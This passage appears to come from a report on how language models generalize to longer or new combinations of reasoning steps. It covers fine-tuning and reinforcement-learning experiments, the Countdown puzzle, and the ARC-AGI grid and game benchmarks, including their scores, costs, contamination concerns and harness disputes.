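With more varied training, models combine familiar steps in new ways. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on strings of six symbols with five operations, such as reversing a string or removing duplicates. The model had already been trained on ordinary text, so the researchers knew only the last part of its training data. They compared three training sets with about 5,000 steps each. The last column of the table shows the step accuracy implied by the *pⁿ* formula, calculated as the ninth root of the nine-step score.

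| Training set | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps | Implied step accuracy at 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 single steps | 92% | 63% | 36% | 22% | 84.6% |
| 1,660 chains of three steps | 99% | 96% | 89% | 79% | 97.5% |
| 833 chains of three steps and 500 of five | 100% | 98% | 94% | 90% | 98.9% |

With the same amount of practice, models trained on chains of steps did much better than models trained on isolated steps. The model trained on single steps had an implied accuracy per step of 97% on three-step problems but only 85% on nine-step ones. Training on chains removed most of this decline. No training set gave more than 6% accuracy on nine-step problems unless the model wrote out its steps in a chain of thought.

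In another experiment, Liang and colleagues left one operation out of all the longer training chains and showed it only in single-step examples. The models still solved between 67% and 87% of nine-step problems, depending on the operation. If the operation at each step is chosen at random from the five, only about 13% of nine-step problems would not include the one left out of the longer chains, so the models must have used it in combinations they had not seen in training.

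Differences between the two experiments could explain why this result seems to be the opposite of the letter study's. Five operations leave far less room for a false rule than two. The single-step examples also showed what the missing operation does, and each written step listed the remaining operations. When Liang and colleagues removed that list and the current input from the written steps, average accuracy at seven steps fell from 85% to 68%.

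They also prove a bound that fits these results. If a model always picks its most probable token and picks a wrong one, the right token had a probability of at most one half, so its loss was at least ln(2). For steps of *k* tokens, the average loss on a step with a mistake is therefore at least ln(2)/*k*. Since the final answer can go wrong only if some step does, its expected loss is at most

(*Bk*/ln 2) × (sum of the expected losses at each step),

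where *B* is again the largest possible loss. A new combination is thus safe if every step is familiar and reliable. The sum still grows with the number of steps, and the guarantee weakens if the states that arise along the new chain differ from those in training. A model that has learned F1 only after F2 has not learned a step it can use anywhere.

Reinforcement learning gives a similar contrast between single steps and chains of steps. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used operations on data structures, which are ways of organising data in a program. A single-step problem might be to insert 4 at position 2 in the list 1, 2, 3, counting positions from zero. A longer problem would add two more steps, deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives 2, 5, 4, 3.

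Training on single operations improved performance on those operations but did not reliably help with sequences, while training on sequences helped with both. The difference was largest on a task that splits into branches and later combines their results. All the models did the individual operations almost perfectly, but those trained only on single operations scored close to zero on longer versions of the whole task. Those trained on the whole task did much better, although they also got worse as the problems got larger.

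The comparison gave both groups the same number of training steps, but a sequence contains several operations, so the second group got more practice. Liang et al. matched the number of operations and still found that chains worked better, which suggests that extra practice isn't the whole explanation. He et al. also compared training methods, using problems of sizes 5 to 10 for training and sizes up to 30 for testing. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions gave good results at the trained sizes but much worse ones on larger problems, while reinforcement learning held up better.

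### Between the training examples and beyond them

Better training does not always enable a model to solve problems far outside the range it trained on. In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Valle and Reid (2026) trained models with about a million parameters on strings of nested brackets. In one task, the model had to give the opening brackets that lead to the most deeply nested pair. For (()[{}]), the answer is ([{. The program that generated the strings could produce so many that a model practically never trained on the same one twice.

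Models trained on strings of a single depth solved almost all new strings of that depth but none of other depths. Valle and Reid then trained models on many depths, leaving some out. They compared models that answered immediately with models that first removed unneeded brackets step by step.

| Depths left out of training | Immediate answer | Written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 94% | 95% |
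| A range in the middle | 81% | 98% |
| The deepest | 51% | 67% |
| The shallowest | 40% | 22% |

Varied training therefore closed most of the gap at depths between those practised, but not at depths beyond them. When the researchers replaced the written steps with dots, accuracy on the middle range fell from 98% to 4%, so the extra tokens alone did not explain the improvement. The last row shows that a problem can lie beyond the training range without being harder. A shallow string has an easy answer, but its written solution must remove more brackets and so takes more steps than any in training.

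These are averages over ten training runs of models near the limit of their capacity. Larger models might extend further, but the experiment gives no estimate of how far.

In another case, a gap that looked like a limit of the architecture closed when the researchers changed the format of the data. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, trained an eight-layer model on invented facts and on questions that combine two of them. An everyday equivalent is learning that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, then saying when Barack's wife was born. The model had to answer in a single pass, without first writing the intermediate answer ("Michelle" in this example).

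The training data included every fact on its own, but 5% of the facts never appeared in a combined question. The model scored near zero on combinations of those facts, however well it did on other combinations. According to an explanation suggested by earlier research, the lower layers find the intermediate person and the upper layers then look up the second fact, but a fact that appeared only on its own in training may not be stored where the upper layers can use it.

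Venuto and Venuto therefore showed the model every fact a second time, with a placeholder in front to put the fact in the position of the second half of a combined question. They added no combined questions and did not enlarge the model. Accuracy on the untrained combinations eventually rose to 100%.

The repair failed when the researchers used the new format for the 5% of facts and no others, because nothing then linked that format to the combined questions. When they left some of the 5% out of the new format, the gain was partial. On a graph with ten times as many people and relations, accuracy had not reached 100% by the end of training. The experiment rules out a fixed limit for this architecture and task, but it also supports the coverage reading, because the model could use each fact in the right position only after practicing it there.

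### Countdown

In the number puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models on puzzles with three or four numbers. The reward was mainly for correct answers, with a small bonus for the right format. They then tested the models on larger puzzles, allowing 32 attempts at each.

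| Model | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers | 6 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 100% | 94% | 68% | 41% |
| 3 billion | 100% | 95% | 68% | 45% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 98% | 75% | 45% |

The scores decline without a sharp drop at the edge of the training range. Random guessing could not produce these scores. There are about 31 million ways to write an expression with six numbers, so 32 random tries would rarely solve even a puzzle with thousands of solutions.

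Park and colleagues tested new structures at a familiar length by removing from the training data all puzzles built on the pattern A/B + C and its four-number extensions. The model still learned to use these patterns, first the short one and later the longer ones. However, many puzzles have several solutions, so the model may sometimes have used a removed pattern to solve another puzzle and been rewarded for it.

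Some structures remained hard. One way to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8 is 8 / (3 − 8/3), but a model that writes from left to right must write "8 divided by" before it has worked out the bracket. Among expressions whose main operation was division, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 61% of the time when one number was divided by an expression containing the other three, and 88% when each side of the division had two numbers. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 80% and 91%, so the gap narrowed with size. Models that learned from worked solutions did not show this weakness, which suggests that it comes from the training method rather than the puzzle.

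### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Park and colleagues argue against the view, which they attribute partly to Yue and colleagues, that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already had. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues tested models on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models, called base models, solved more problems with many attempts.

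An example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance per attempt of solving each problem on a test. After training, it has a 90% chance on each of 60% of the problems and no chance on the rest.

| Attempts per problem (*k*) | Base model, pass@k | Trained model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 54% |
| 10 | 18% | 59.99% or more |
| 50 | 64% | 60% |
| 200 | 98% | 60% |

Reinforcement learning has made the model much more likely to solve a problem in a single attempt, but it has also removed some rare successes. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what such training can achieve. On this account, reinforcement learning can make a model reliable on harder problems, but only on those the base model already solves occasionally.

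One objection to pass@k is that a model can score well by luck if it gets enough attempts. Every answer in the AIME competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get about 64% of the questions right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Luck cannot explain the crossover on programming problems, because a random string of symbols almost never works. But on both kinds of problem, a user needs some way to recognise the one good answer among hundreds.

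A deeper objection concerns tasks with many parts. Suppose a task consists of ten problems like those in the example, all from the 60% that the trained model can solve. The base model completes the task about once in 10¹⁷ attempts, and the trained model about 35% of the time. The base model can sometimes solve each problem on its own, but in practice only the trained model can complete the task. Whether this counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, but the point at which performance collapses has certainly moved.

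*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives this argument a mathematical form. Rajaraman and colleagues study machines that update a state one step at a time, as when adding a long list of numbers. If a base model solves ten-step blocks half the time, and its success on each block is independent of the others, it will solve a 1,000-step problem about once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning would almost never find a success to reward. The researchers prove that a learner can instead start with short blocks, become reliable at them and combine them into longer ones. The base model needs reasonable success only on the short blocks.

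The proof assumes that the learner can check the outcome and that each state contains everything needed for the next step. It also covers simplified learners, not transformers that read their whole history. It therefore shows that reinforcement learning is not always limited by the base model's success rate on full-length problems, but it doesn't show how often real training gets past that limit.

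The Countdown experiment is closer to practice. The base model could already write expressions of the removed forms, but it very rarely used them on the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. After training on other patterns, it used the removed forms successfully. This is hard to describe as merely repeating whole solutions that the base model often found, but it fits a modest version of Yue and colleagues' view, in which training strengthens existing parts and the model then combines them. The combining is not automatic, because in the results of He and colleagues, models rewarded for single operations often still failed to solve long sequences.

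### Size, data and training method

In these experiments, what the models practised mattered more than their size. Practising mixed chains instead of single steps, for the same amount of practice, raised Qwen3-4B's nine-step score from 22% to 90%. More than quadrupling the size of the Countdown model raised its six-number score by only four points. Training method also mattered, though the evidence that reinforcement learning extends further than training on worked solutions comes from fewer comparisons. The range of sizes was also narrow, reaching only 3 billion parameters for models trained from scratch and 14 billion for fine-tuned ones.

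The scores cannot be applied to frontier models, the most capable systems of their time. Those models have trained on a vast range of tasks, so they are rarely as limited as a model trained on only three of four pairs of operations. A false rule that fits three pairs is unlikely to fit such varied data. However, the clearest successes with long chains and Countdown came from models already trained on large amounts of text, some of which may have contained similar problems.

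The mechanism is more likely than the numbers to carry over to frontier models. A model of any size can learn a shortcut that its training never penalizes, and training on problems where the shortcut fails can remove it. Outsiders usually cannot search a frontier model's training data for such problems, so they have to build test problems that are unlikely to resemble that data.

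## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: grid puzzles meant to resist memorisation

The best-known problems of this sort are the grid puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so practising one does not reveal the answer to another.

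*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) uses a simple puzzle as an illustration. The input is a three-by-three grid with one grey cell in each row. The output fills each row with a single colour, which depends on where its grey cell was.

| Row of the input | Row of the output |
|---|---|
| grey, empty, empty | red, red, red |
| empty, grey, empty | yellow, yellow, yellow |
| empty, empty, grey | green, green, green |

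If the grey cells in a new input are on the right in the top row and on the left in the other two, the answer is a green row above two red ones. The solver gets two attempts, and an attempt succeeds only if every cell is correct.

Chollet (2019) explained the idea behind the puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a particular game shows little about a system's intelligence, because developers can reach any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Measuring it requires accounting for the range of tasks, how much they differ from anything the system has met, what the system knew at the start and how much practice it had. If one system needs three examples to reach a score and another needs a million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

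The puzzles are designed so that test-takers start with equal knowledge. They require no language or facts about the world, only ideas that children usually have by the age of four, such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) agrees with Chollet that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC-AGI may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. A score alone also leaves out efficiency, the focus of Chollet's definition. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

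### Near zero for years, then o3

The original test, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 400 public puzzles for training, 400 public ones for evaluation and 100 private ones for competitions. In mid-2024 its organisers added 100 semi-private puzzles for testing companies' models. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

Language models did very badly at first. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved 5% in 2024. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) note in *ARC-AGI-2* that developers scaled up such models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024.

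In December 2024 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published results for a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. OpenAI chose two settings, which differed in how many times the model tried each puzzle.

| Attempts per puzzle | Semi-private score | Public evaluation score | Tokens per semi-private puzzle | Estimated cost per semi-private puzzle |
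|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 82.8% | 335,000 | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 91.5% | 57 million | $4,560 |

Both settings averaged about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the extra inference compute went into more attempts rather than longer chains of thought. Making about 170 times as many attempts raised the semi-private score by 12 points.

The costs are rough estimates, because OpenAI had not set a price for the preview and ARC Prize used other models' prices instead. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024), published on the day of the announcement, quoted $6,677 for the 400 public puzzles at the cheaper setting, or about $17 each. Chollet and colleagues later put the cost per puzzle at $200 for the cheaper setting and $20,000 for the more expensive one. Paying a person to solve a puzzle would cost about $5.

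OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. Those puzzles are meant for training, but ARC Prize had not tested a version that wasn't trained on them, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much the training had helped. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, and it scored 53% on the semi-private puzzles at its medium setting.

Chollet explained the jump by comparing a language model to a store of small programs. In his account, a prompt retrieves one program and runs it. Training can add any number of programs, but the model can't combine them into a new one for a new puzzle. He thought o3 did combine them, by searching through possible chains of thought guided by some kind of evaluator, though he called this speculation. He concluded that no amount of extra computation would have got these results from GPT-4. He also wrote that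 o3 was not artificial general intelligence. It still failed about 9% of the public puzzles, which people find straightforward, and he expected it to score below 30% on the next version of the test.

The early scores can't prove his claim about GPT-4, because they were near zero and don't show where performance will level off. Systems far smaller than GPT-4 provide better evidence that size was not what mattered.

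### Program search and very small networks

For several years, the best approach was to search for a program. The developer wrote a list of basic operations, such as rotating, cropping or recolouring a grid, and the computer tried sequences of them until one reproduced every example in the puzzle. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the private puzzles this way, and that year's entries together solved 49%.

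Searching through possible programs works only for short rules, because the number of programs grows rapidly with length. With 100 operations, there are a million sequences of three and ten billion sequences of five. Chollet and colleagues saw the method's success as a sign of a flaw in ARC-AGI-1, since nearly half of the private puzzles might reward computing power instead of efficient reasoning.

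Another route is to keep training at test time. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once it is in use, but with test-time training, the system trains further on each puzzle's examples before answering. The record was about 34% before the 2024 competition. Two teams that adapted their models at test time reached 53.5% and 55.5%, shortly before o3.

Some networks that use this approach have no earlier training. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe CompressARC, which has 76,000 parameters and starts from random values for each puzzle. It trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes, looking for the shortest description of its grids, and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters, makes a guess, revises it up to 16 times, and scores 45%.

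These networks have become cheaper and better. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on the training puzzles and the examples from the evaluation puzzles, with the answers hidden. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter model trained only on ARC data. Both scores are on the public evaluation puzzles, which tend to be easier than the private ones and whose answers developers can look up.

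A model can therefore score well on ARC-AGI-1 without large-scale pre-training. This supports Chollet's view that method mattered more than size. But Cognizant's model was built for these grids and does nothing else, which strengthens the objection that the test measures aptitude for one class of puzzle.

In practice, pre-training alone seems to have had a ceiling, though nobody has shown that a much larger GPT-4 would have stayed near zero. Four years of larger models barely raised scores, and the systems that did well searched, adapted to each puzzle or reasoned at length. But most of them had also trained on ARC puzzles, so their scores could reflect that training as well as the new methods. CompressARC is the clearest exception because it trains only on the puzzle it is solving, although its designers built some of the grids' symmetries into the network.

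### Longer rules in the same format

ARC-AGI-2, released in early 2025, uses the same kinds of grid but more complicated rules. In one puzzle the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each into the hole that matches its shape. In others, each object's position depends on where the previous one went, or a symbol in the grid changes how the rule applies. Such rules are hard to find by brute-force search because they take long programs to express.

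To check that people could solve the puzzles, Chollet and colleagues tested 407 members of the public in a conference room. The participants made 13,405 attempts at candidate puzzles, and the typical attempt took a little over two minutes. At least two people solved each puzzle that made it into the evaluation sets, so reports often give the human score as 100%. Individual attempts, however, succeeded between two thirds and three quarters of the time, depending on how one counts them.

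AI systems' scores fell much further than people's did. The table's May 2025 scores come from Chollet and colleagues, who treat anything below 5% as noise. Most of the later scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the February 2026 figure comes from IntuitionLabs, which compiles other outlets' reports.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 2024 competition winner | 56% | 2.5% |
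| May 2025 | o3 (medium) | 53% | 3% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | – | 84.6% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

The best models went from noise-level scores to more than 90% in about 14 months, which rules out a fixed limit on puzzles of this kind. They also score higher than the average person in the human tests. Progress is uneven across models, though. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and Reflection's Beam 1.0, both released in October 2026, scored 1.9% and 23.5%.

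Ten of the models on ARC Prize's list score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. They may all be failing the same ambiguous or faulty item, in which case the missing 1.5% is due to a flaw in the test.

### What raised the scores

A few comparisons on ARC-AGI-2 change one thing at a time, or nearly so.

| What changed | Comparison | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference compute | Claude Opus 5 at high effort, then at maximum effort | 88.3% | 90.4% |
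| Search system | Gemini 3 Pro alone, then inside Poetiq's system | 31% | 54% |
| Program search | NVARC alone, then combined with AlexNot | 24% | 31.5% |
| New model | Gemini 3 Pro, then Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 77.1% |

The first row is the cleanest comparison because ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives scores for one model at two levels of effort. The small gain is typical near the top. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, scores usually level off as a model thinks for longer.

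Poetiq, an AI company, got a larger gain by building software around an existing model. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* explains that the system has the model write a program for each puzzle, runs the program, corrects its errors and combines several runs. The cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to about $31, so part of the gain came from inference compute. But TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that Google's own Deep Think mode scored only 45% at the time and cost $77 per puzzle, so how the system used the compute also mattered.

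The puzzles suit this method unusually well because each comes with examples that can expose a wrong program. Even if a model rarely writes a correct program, it can write many, and the software discards those that fail on the examples. Some wrong programs pass this check, but the method would help much less on tasks without one.

The third row combines two very different systems, NVARC and AlexNot. NVARC, which won the 2025 competition, is a network that trained on large numbers of synthetic puzzles and then trained again on each test puzzle. AlexNot, which Case and Danger describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, has no neural network. It searches for the programs that describe a puzzle's grids most compactly, and by itself it solves 13% of the public evaluation puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. The row's two scores come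 from different sets of hidden puzzles, so the true gain could be somewhat larger or smaller than it looks.

The last row shows the biggest gain, which is also the hardest to explain because outsiders don't know how much Google changed the model's size, data or post-training. The score for Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from IntuitionLabs. Training on synthetic puzzles may explain part of the gain. Free programs can produce endless new versions of the public training puzzles, and any company could train on them. Chollet and colleagues credit NVARC's success partly to synthetic data, but they report only one score for the whole system, so readers can't separate the effect of synthetic data from that of training at test time.

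Cheap systems remain far behind. Competition entries may spend $50 on 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each, and NVARC combined with AlexNot scores 31.5% under the competition's limits. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that closing the remaining accuracy gap was mostly a matter of engineering, while closing the efficiency gap still needed new ideas. Falling prices for large models do not settle whether the efficiency gap is closing, because the price of an answer leaves out most of the data and practice that went into the model, which Chollet's definition counts. Vakde's 67 cents covers both training and answers.

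### What a private test set rules out

A test set that stays private rules out the simplest explanation of a high score, that the model has seen the answers. The competitions from 2020 to 2024 all used the same 100 private puzzles and gave entrants about 10,000 scores on them, so teams could gradually tune their systems to those puzzles. ARC Prize tests companies' models on the semi-private puzzles, which it has to send to the companies' servers. Unless ARC Prize has run a system on the semi-private puzzles itself, the system's score in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* has less protection, because it is the developer's own result on public puzzles.

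Keeping the test puzzles secret also can't stop a model from practising on similar ones. Chollet and colleagues believe this has happened with both versions of the test. Their software gives a model each grid as rows of digits and mentions neither ARC nor colours. Gemini 3 Deep Think nevertheless referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, which are the colours ARC uses for those digits. Chollet and colleagues infer that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. They could not tell whether Google had included it on purpose or how much it had helped.

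Knowing the format is not enough to solve the puzzles. The released o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 but 3% on ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format. Later models must have become better at combining several rules, but this could have come from general improvements in reasoning or from practice on thousands of harder grid puzzles. A high score on a private set of the same kind of puzzle can't show which, because either could produce it.

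Beger and colleagues tested whether models can do more with a rule than fill in one grid. They asked five leading models to write a program for the rule, judge whether five new input-output pairs followed it, invent a pair of their own, repair a faulty one and work backwards from an output to a possible input. On the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, the three proprietary models gave the correct grid 84–89% of the time. But each of the five models passed all five tasks on only 21–58% of these puzzles, and on 1–8% of 50 new puzzles that the team made by hand.

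Part of the first drop occurs because a model has to succeed five times instead of once. The second drop is consistent with the coverage explanation, but the team estimated that the new puzzles were also harder, and most of the models ran at low reasoning effort. No outside group of people tried the five tasks, so there is no human score for comparison.

The models' inconsistency is harder to dismiss. Beger and colleagues looked at ARC-AGI-1 puzzles where a model had written a correct program but failed one of the other tasks. The model's wrong answer agreed with its program only 21% of the time. Each task was in a fresh conversation, so the model could not see the program, but we would expect a person who had grasped the grey-cell rule to apply it in all five tasks. A model can evidently solve a puzzle without having a rule it can reuse.

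It is therefore partly true that developers learn each public format and that every new version restores the gap. The gap did return with ARC-AGI-2, and models have certainly practised on public puzzles. But the hidden puzzles all have different rules, so a model that solves more than 90% of them has learned something that carries over from one rule to the next, at least within this format. Only a test in a different format can show how much further it carries. In July 2026, Alberto remarked in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that the charts for the first two versions had become almost indistinguishable, while a third version, which replaces the static grids with interactive games, had reopened the gap.

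## ARC-AGI-3 and games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In a game called cd82, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover this, notice a pattern in the top left corner and work out that the goal is to copy it.

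The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help. Each has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games rely on the same basic ideas as the older grid puzzles, plus simple physics, and they avoid letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also describes a check for novelty. The designers considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined.

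Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. As with ARC-AGI-2, the human score of 100% therefore isn't a typical person's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester scored 48%.

ARC Prize published 25 of the games. It uses 55 semi-private ones to test companies' models and keeps another 55 for competitions. The private games are harder than the public ones, and the designers tried to give them different rules.

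### How the score treats slow success

A model gets credit only for levels it completes, and the credit depends on how many actions it took:

level score = (human actions / model actions)²,

up to a maximum of 115%. The human figure is the median among the people who completed the level. Only actions that affect the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes between moves. If the human median is ten actions, the scores are as follows.

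| Model's actions | Level score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 30 | 11% |
| 50 | 4% |
| 100 | 1% |

The case in the last row never occurs in official tests, because ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A model that would have needed 100 actions scores zero on the level.

Later levels also count for more. Level two has twice the weight of level one, level three has three times the weight, and so on. In a game with the minimum of six levels, the weights add up to 21, so the first level is worth 4.8% of the game's score. The final score is the average over all games.

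A model can therefore score near zero even if it completes some levels. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games. If all 55 games had six levels, a model could get this score by completing only the first level of five games, as efficiently as the median person. It could also get this score by completing the first level of all 55 games, and no others, with 3.3 times as many actions as the median person.

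A model earns at least 4% for each game it finishes within the action limit, so with its score GPT-5.5 could have finished at most five of the 55 games. The next OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. That is more than a model could earn from first levels alone, so it must have completed later levels in at least some games.

Counting levels can mislead, because a model can win a level without understanding it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes two public games in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 got past the first level and then got stuck. In ka59, it misunderstood what a click did but still won the level, and it scored 2.04%. In ar25, it worked out that movements were mirrored, but it scored 0.15%.

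Score differences of a few tenths of a percentage point mean very little. At launch, the human baseline was the second-best of the ten testers. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.26% for GPT-5.4. In April, ARC Prize switched to the median, a more lenient baseline, and its revised paper gives 0.50% for Opus 4.6 and 0.20% for GPT-5.4. A more lenient baseline shouldn't lower any score, but GPT-5.4's fell, so something else must have changed.

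### From below 1% to nearly 100%

The scores in this table are for the semi-private games. When ARC Prize tested a model with two kinds of software around it, the table shows both results.

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9% |

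When GPT-5.6 Sol's result appeared, Alberto said that anyone extending the trend would expect models to saturate the test by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra saturated it within about two months, going by the higher of its two scores.

Squaring the ratio makes the rise look steeper than counting completed levels would, much as exact-match scoring did for arithmetic. A model that halves its number of actions quadruples its score on the levels it completes. But a model couldn't get close to 30% just by playing the early levels faster, and it must complete nearly every level to score 99.9%. The rise rules out a fixed limit on games of this kind, whatever caused it.

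### What the failed runs looked like

To find out why the spring models did so badly, ARC Prize reviewed 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on the public games. It wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and checked the findings by hand.

Most often, a model identified what a key did but not how to use it to reach the goal. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key dip the container. It never combined these actions to copy the pattern in the corner, and it scored zero.

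The models also mistook the games for ones they knew, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Breakout. A slight visual resemblance was enough for a model to adopt a whole theory of the game and waste actions testing it. The small models trained on letter puzzles made the same kind of mistake. Both failures are what we would expect if the coverage reading is right.

Third, the models learned little from winning a level. Opus 4.7 won the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while assuming that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

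Opus 4.7 tended to settle on one theory and act on it confidently, even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 produced more theories and was more likely to include the right one, but often didn't use it. In ar25, it identified the mirror effect, then considered whether the game was Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi.

These descriptions are useful, but ARC Prize gives no counts, so readers can't tell how many failures each pattern explains. GPT-5.5 also didn't return its reasoning in the normal test, so ARC Prize relied on separate runs that prompted the model to explain itself. The model may have played differently in those runs.

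Another possible cause is the test itself. OpenAI argued in July 2026 that the test had put its models in the position of a player who forgets after every move why she made it. Such a player would also struggle to build up an understanding of the game.

### What a model may remember between moves

A harness is the software around a model in a test. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains that the harness controls what the model remembers, which tools it has and how often the software calls it, and that ARC-AGI-3 does not specify these choices. ARC Prize deliberately kept its official setup simple. Every model got the same short prompt, which begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The models had no tools, and the harness carried their visible replies over to the next turn.

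OpenAI objected to two features of this setup. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so GPT-5.6 Sol had access to its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold about 42 frames at most.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI's explanation is convincing, even though the company wanted a better score. A model that keeps its conclusions doesn't have to work out the game again at every turn, which would explain both the higher score and the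 shorter output.

OpenAI's 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol is on the easier public games, while Claude Opus 5's 30.2% is on the semi-private ones. OpenAI's result therefore does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol had overtaken Opus 5, although The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, might suggest that it did.

ARC Prize wanted a common harness so that it could compare models under equal conditions and measure the models rather than the skill of the people who build software around them. It also thought that a system with general intelligence should manage a new game without special help, as its human testers had. To show that a score on the public games proves little, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. Researchers who work on harnesses still rely on those games. *VISTA* (2026), which adds visual tools to Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6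 Sol, uses all 25.

ARC Prize concluded that success with a specially built harness doesn't carry over to unseen games. Its main evidence came from a team at Duke University, whose harness let a model run Python code to search its own history. On a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% either way. The Decoder also described the 97.1% as a result on a known game.

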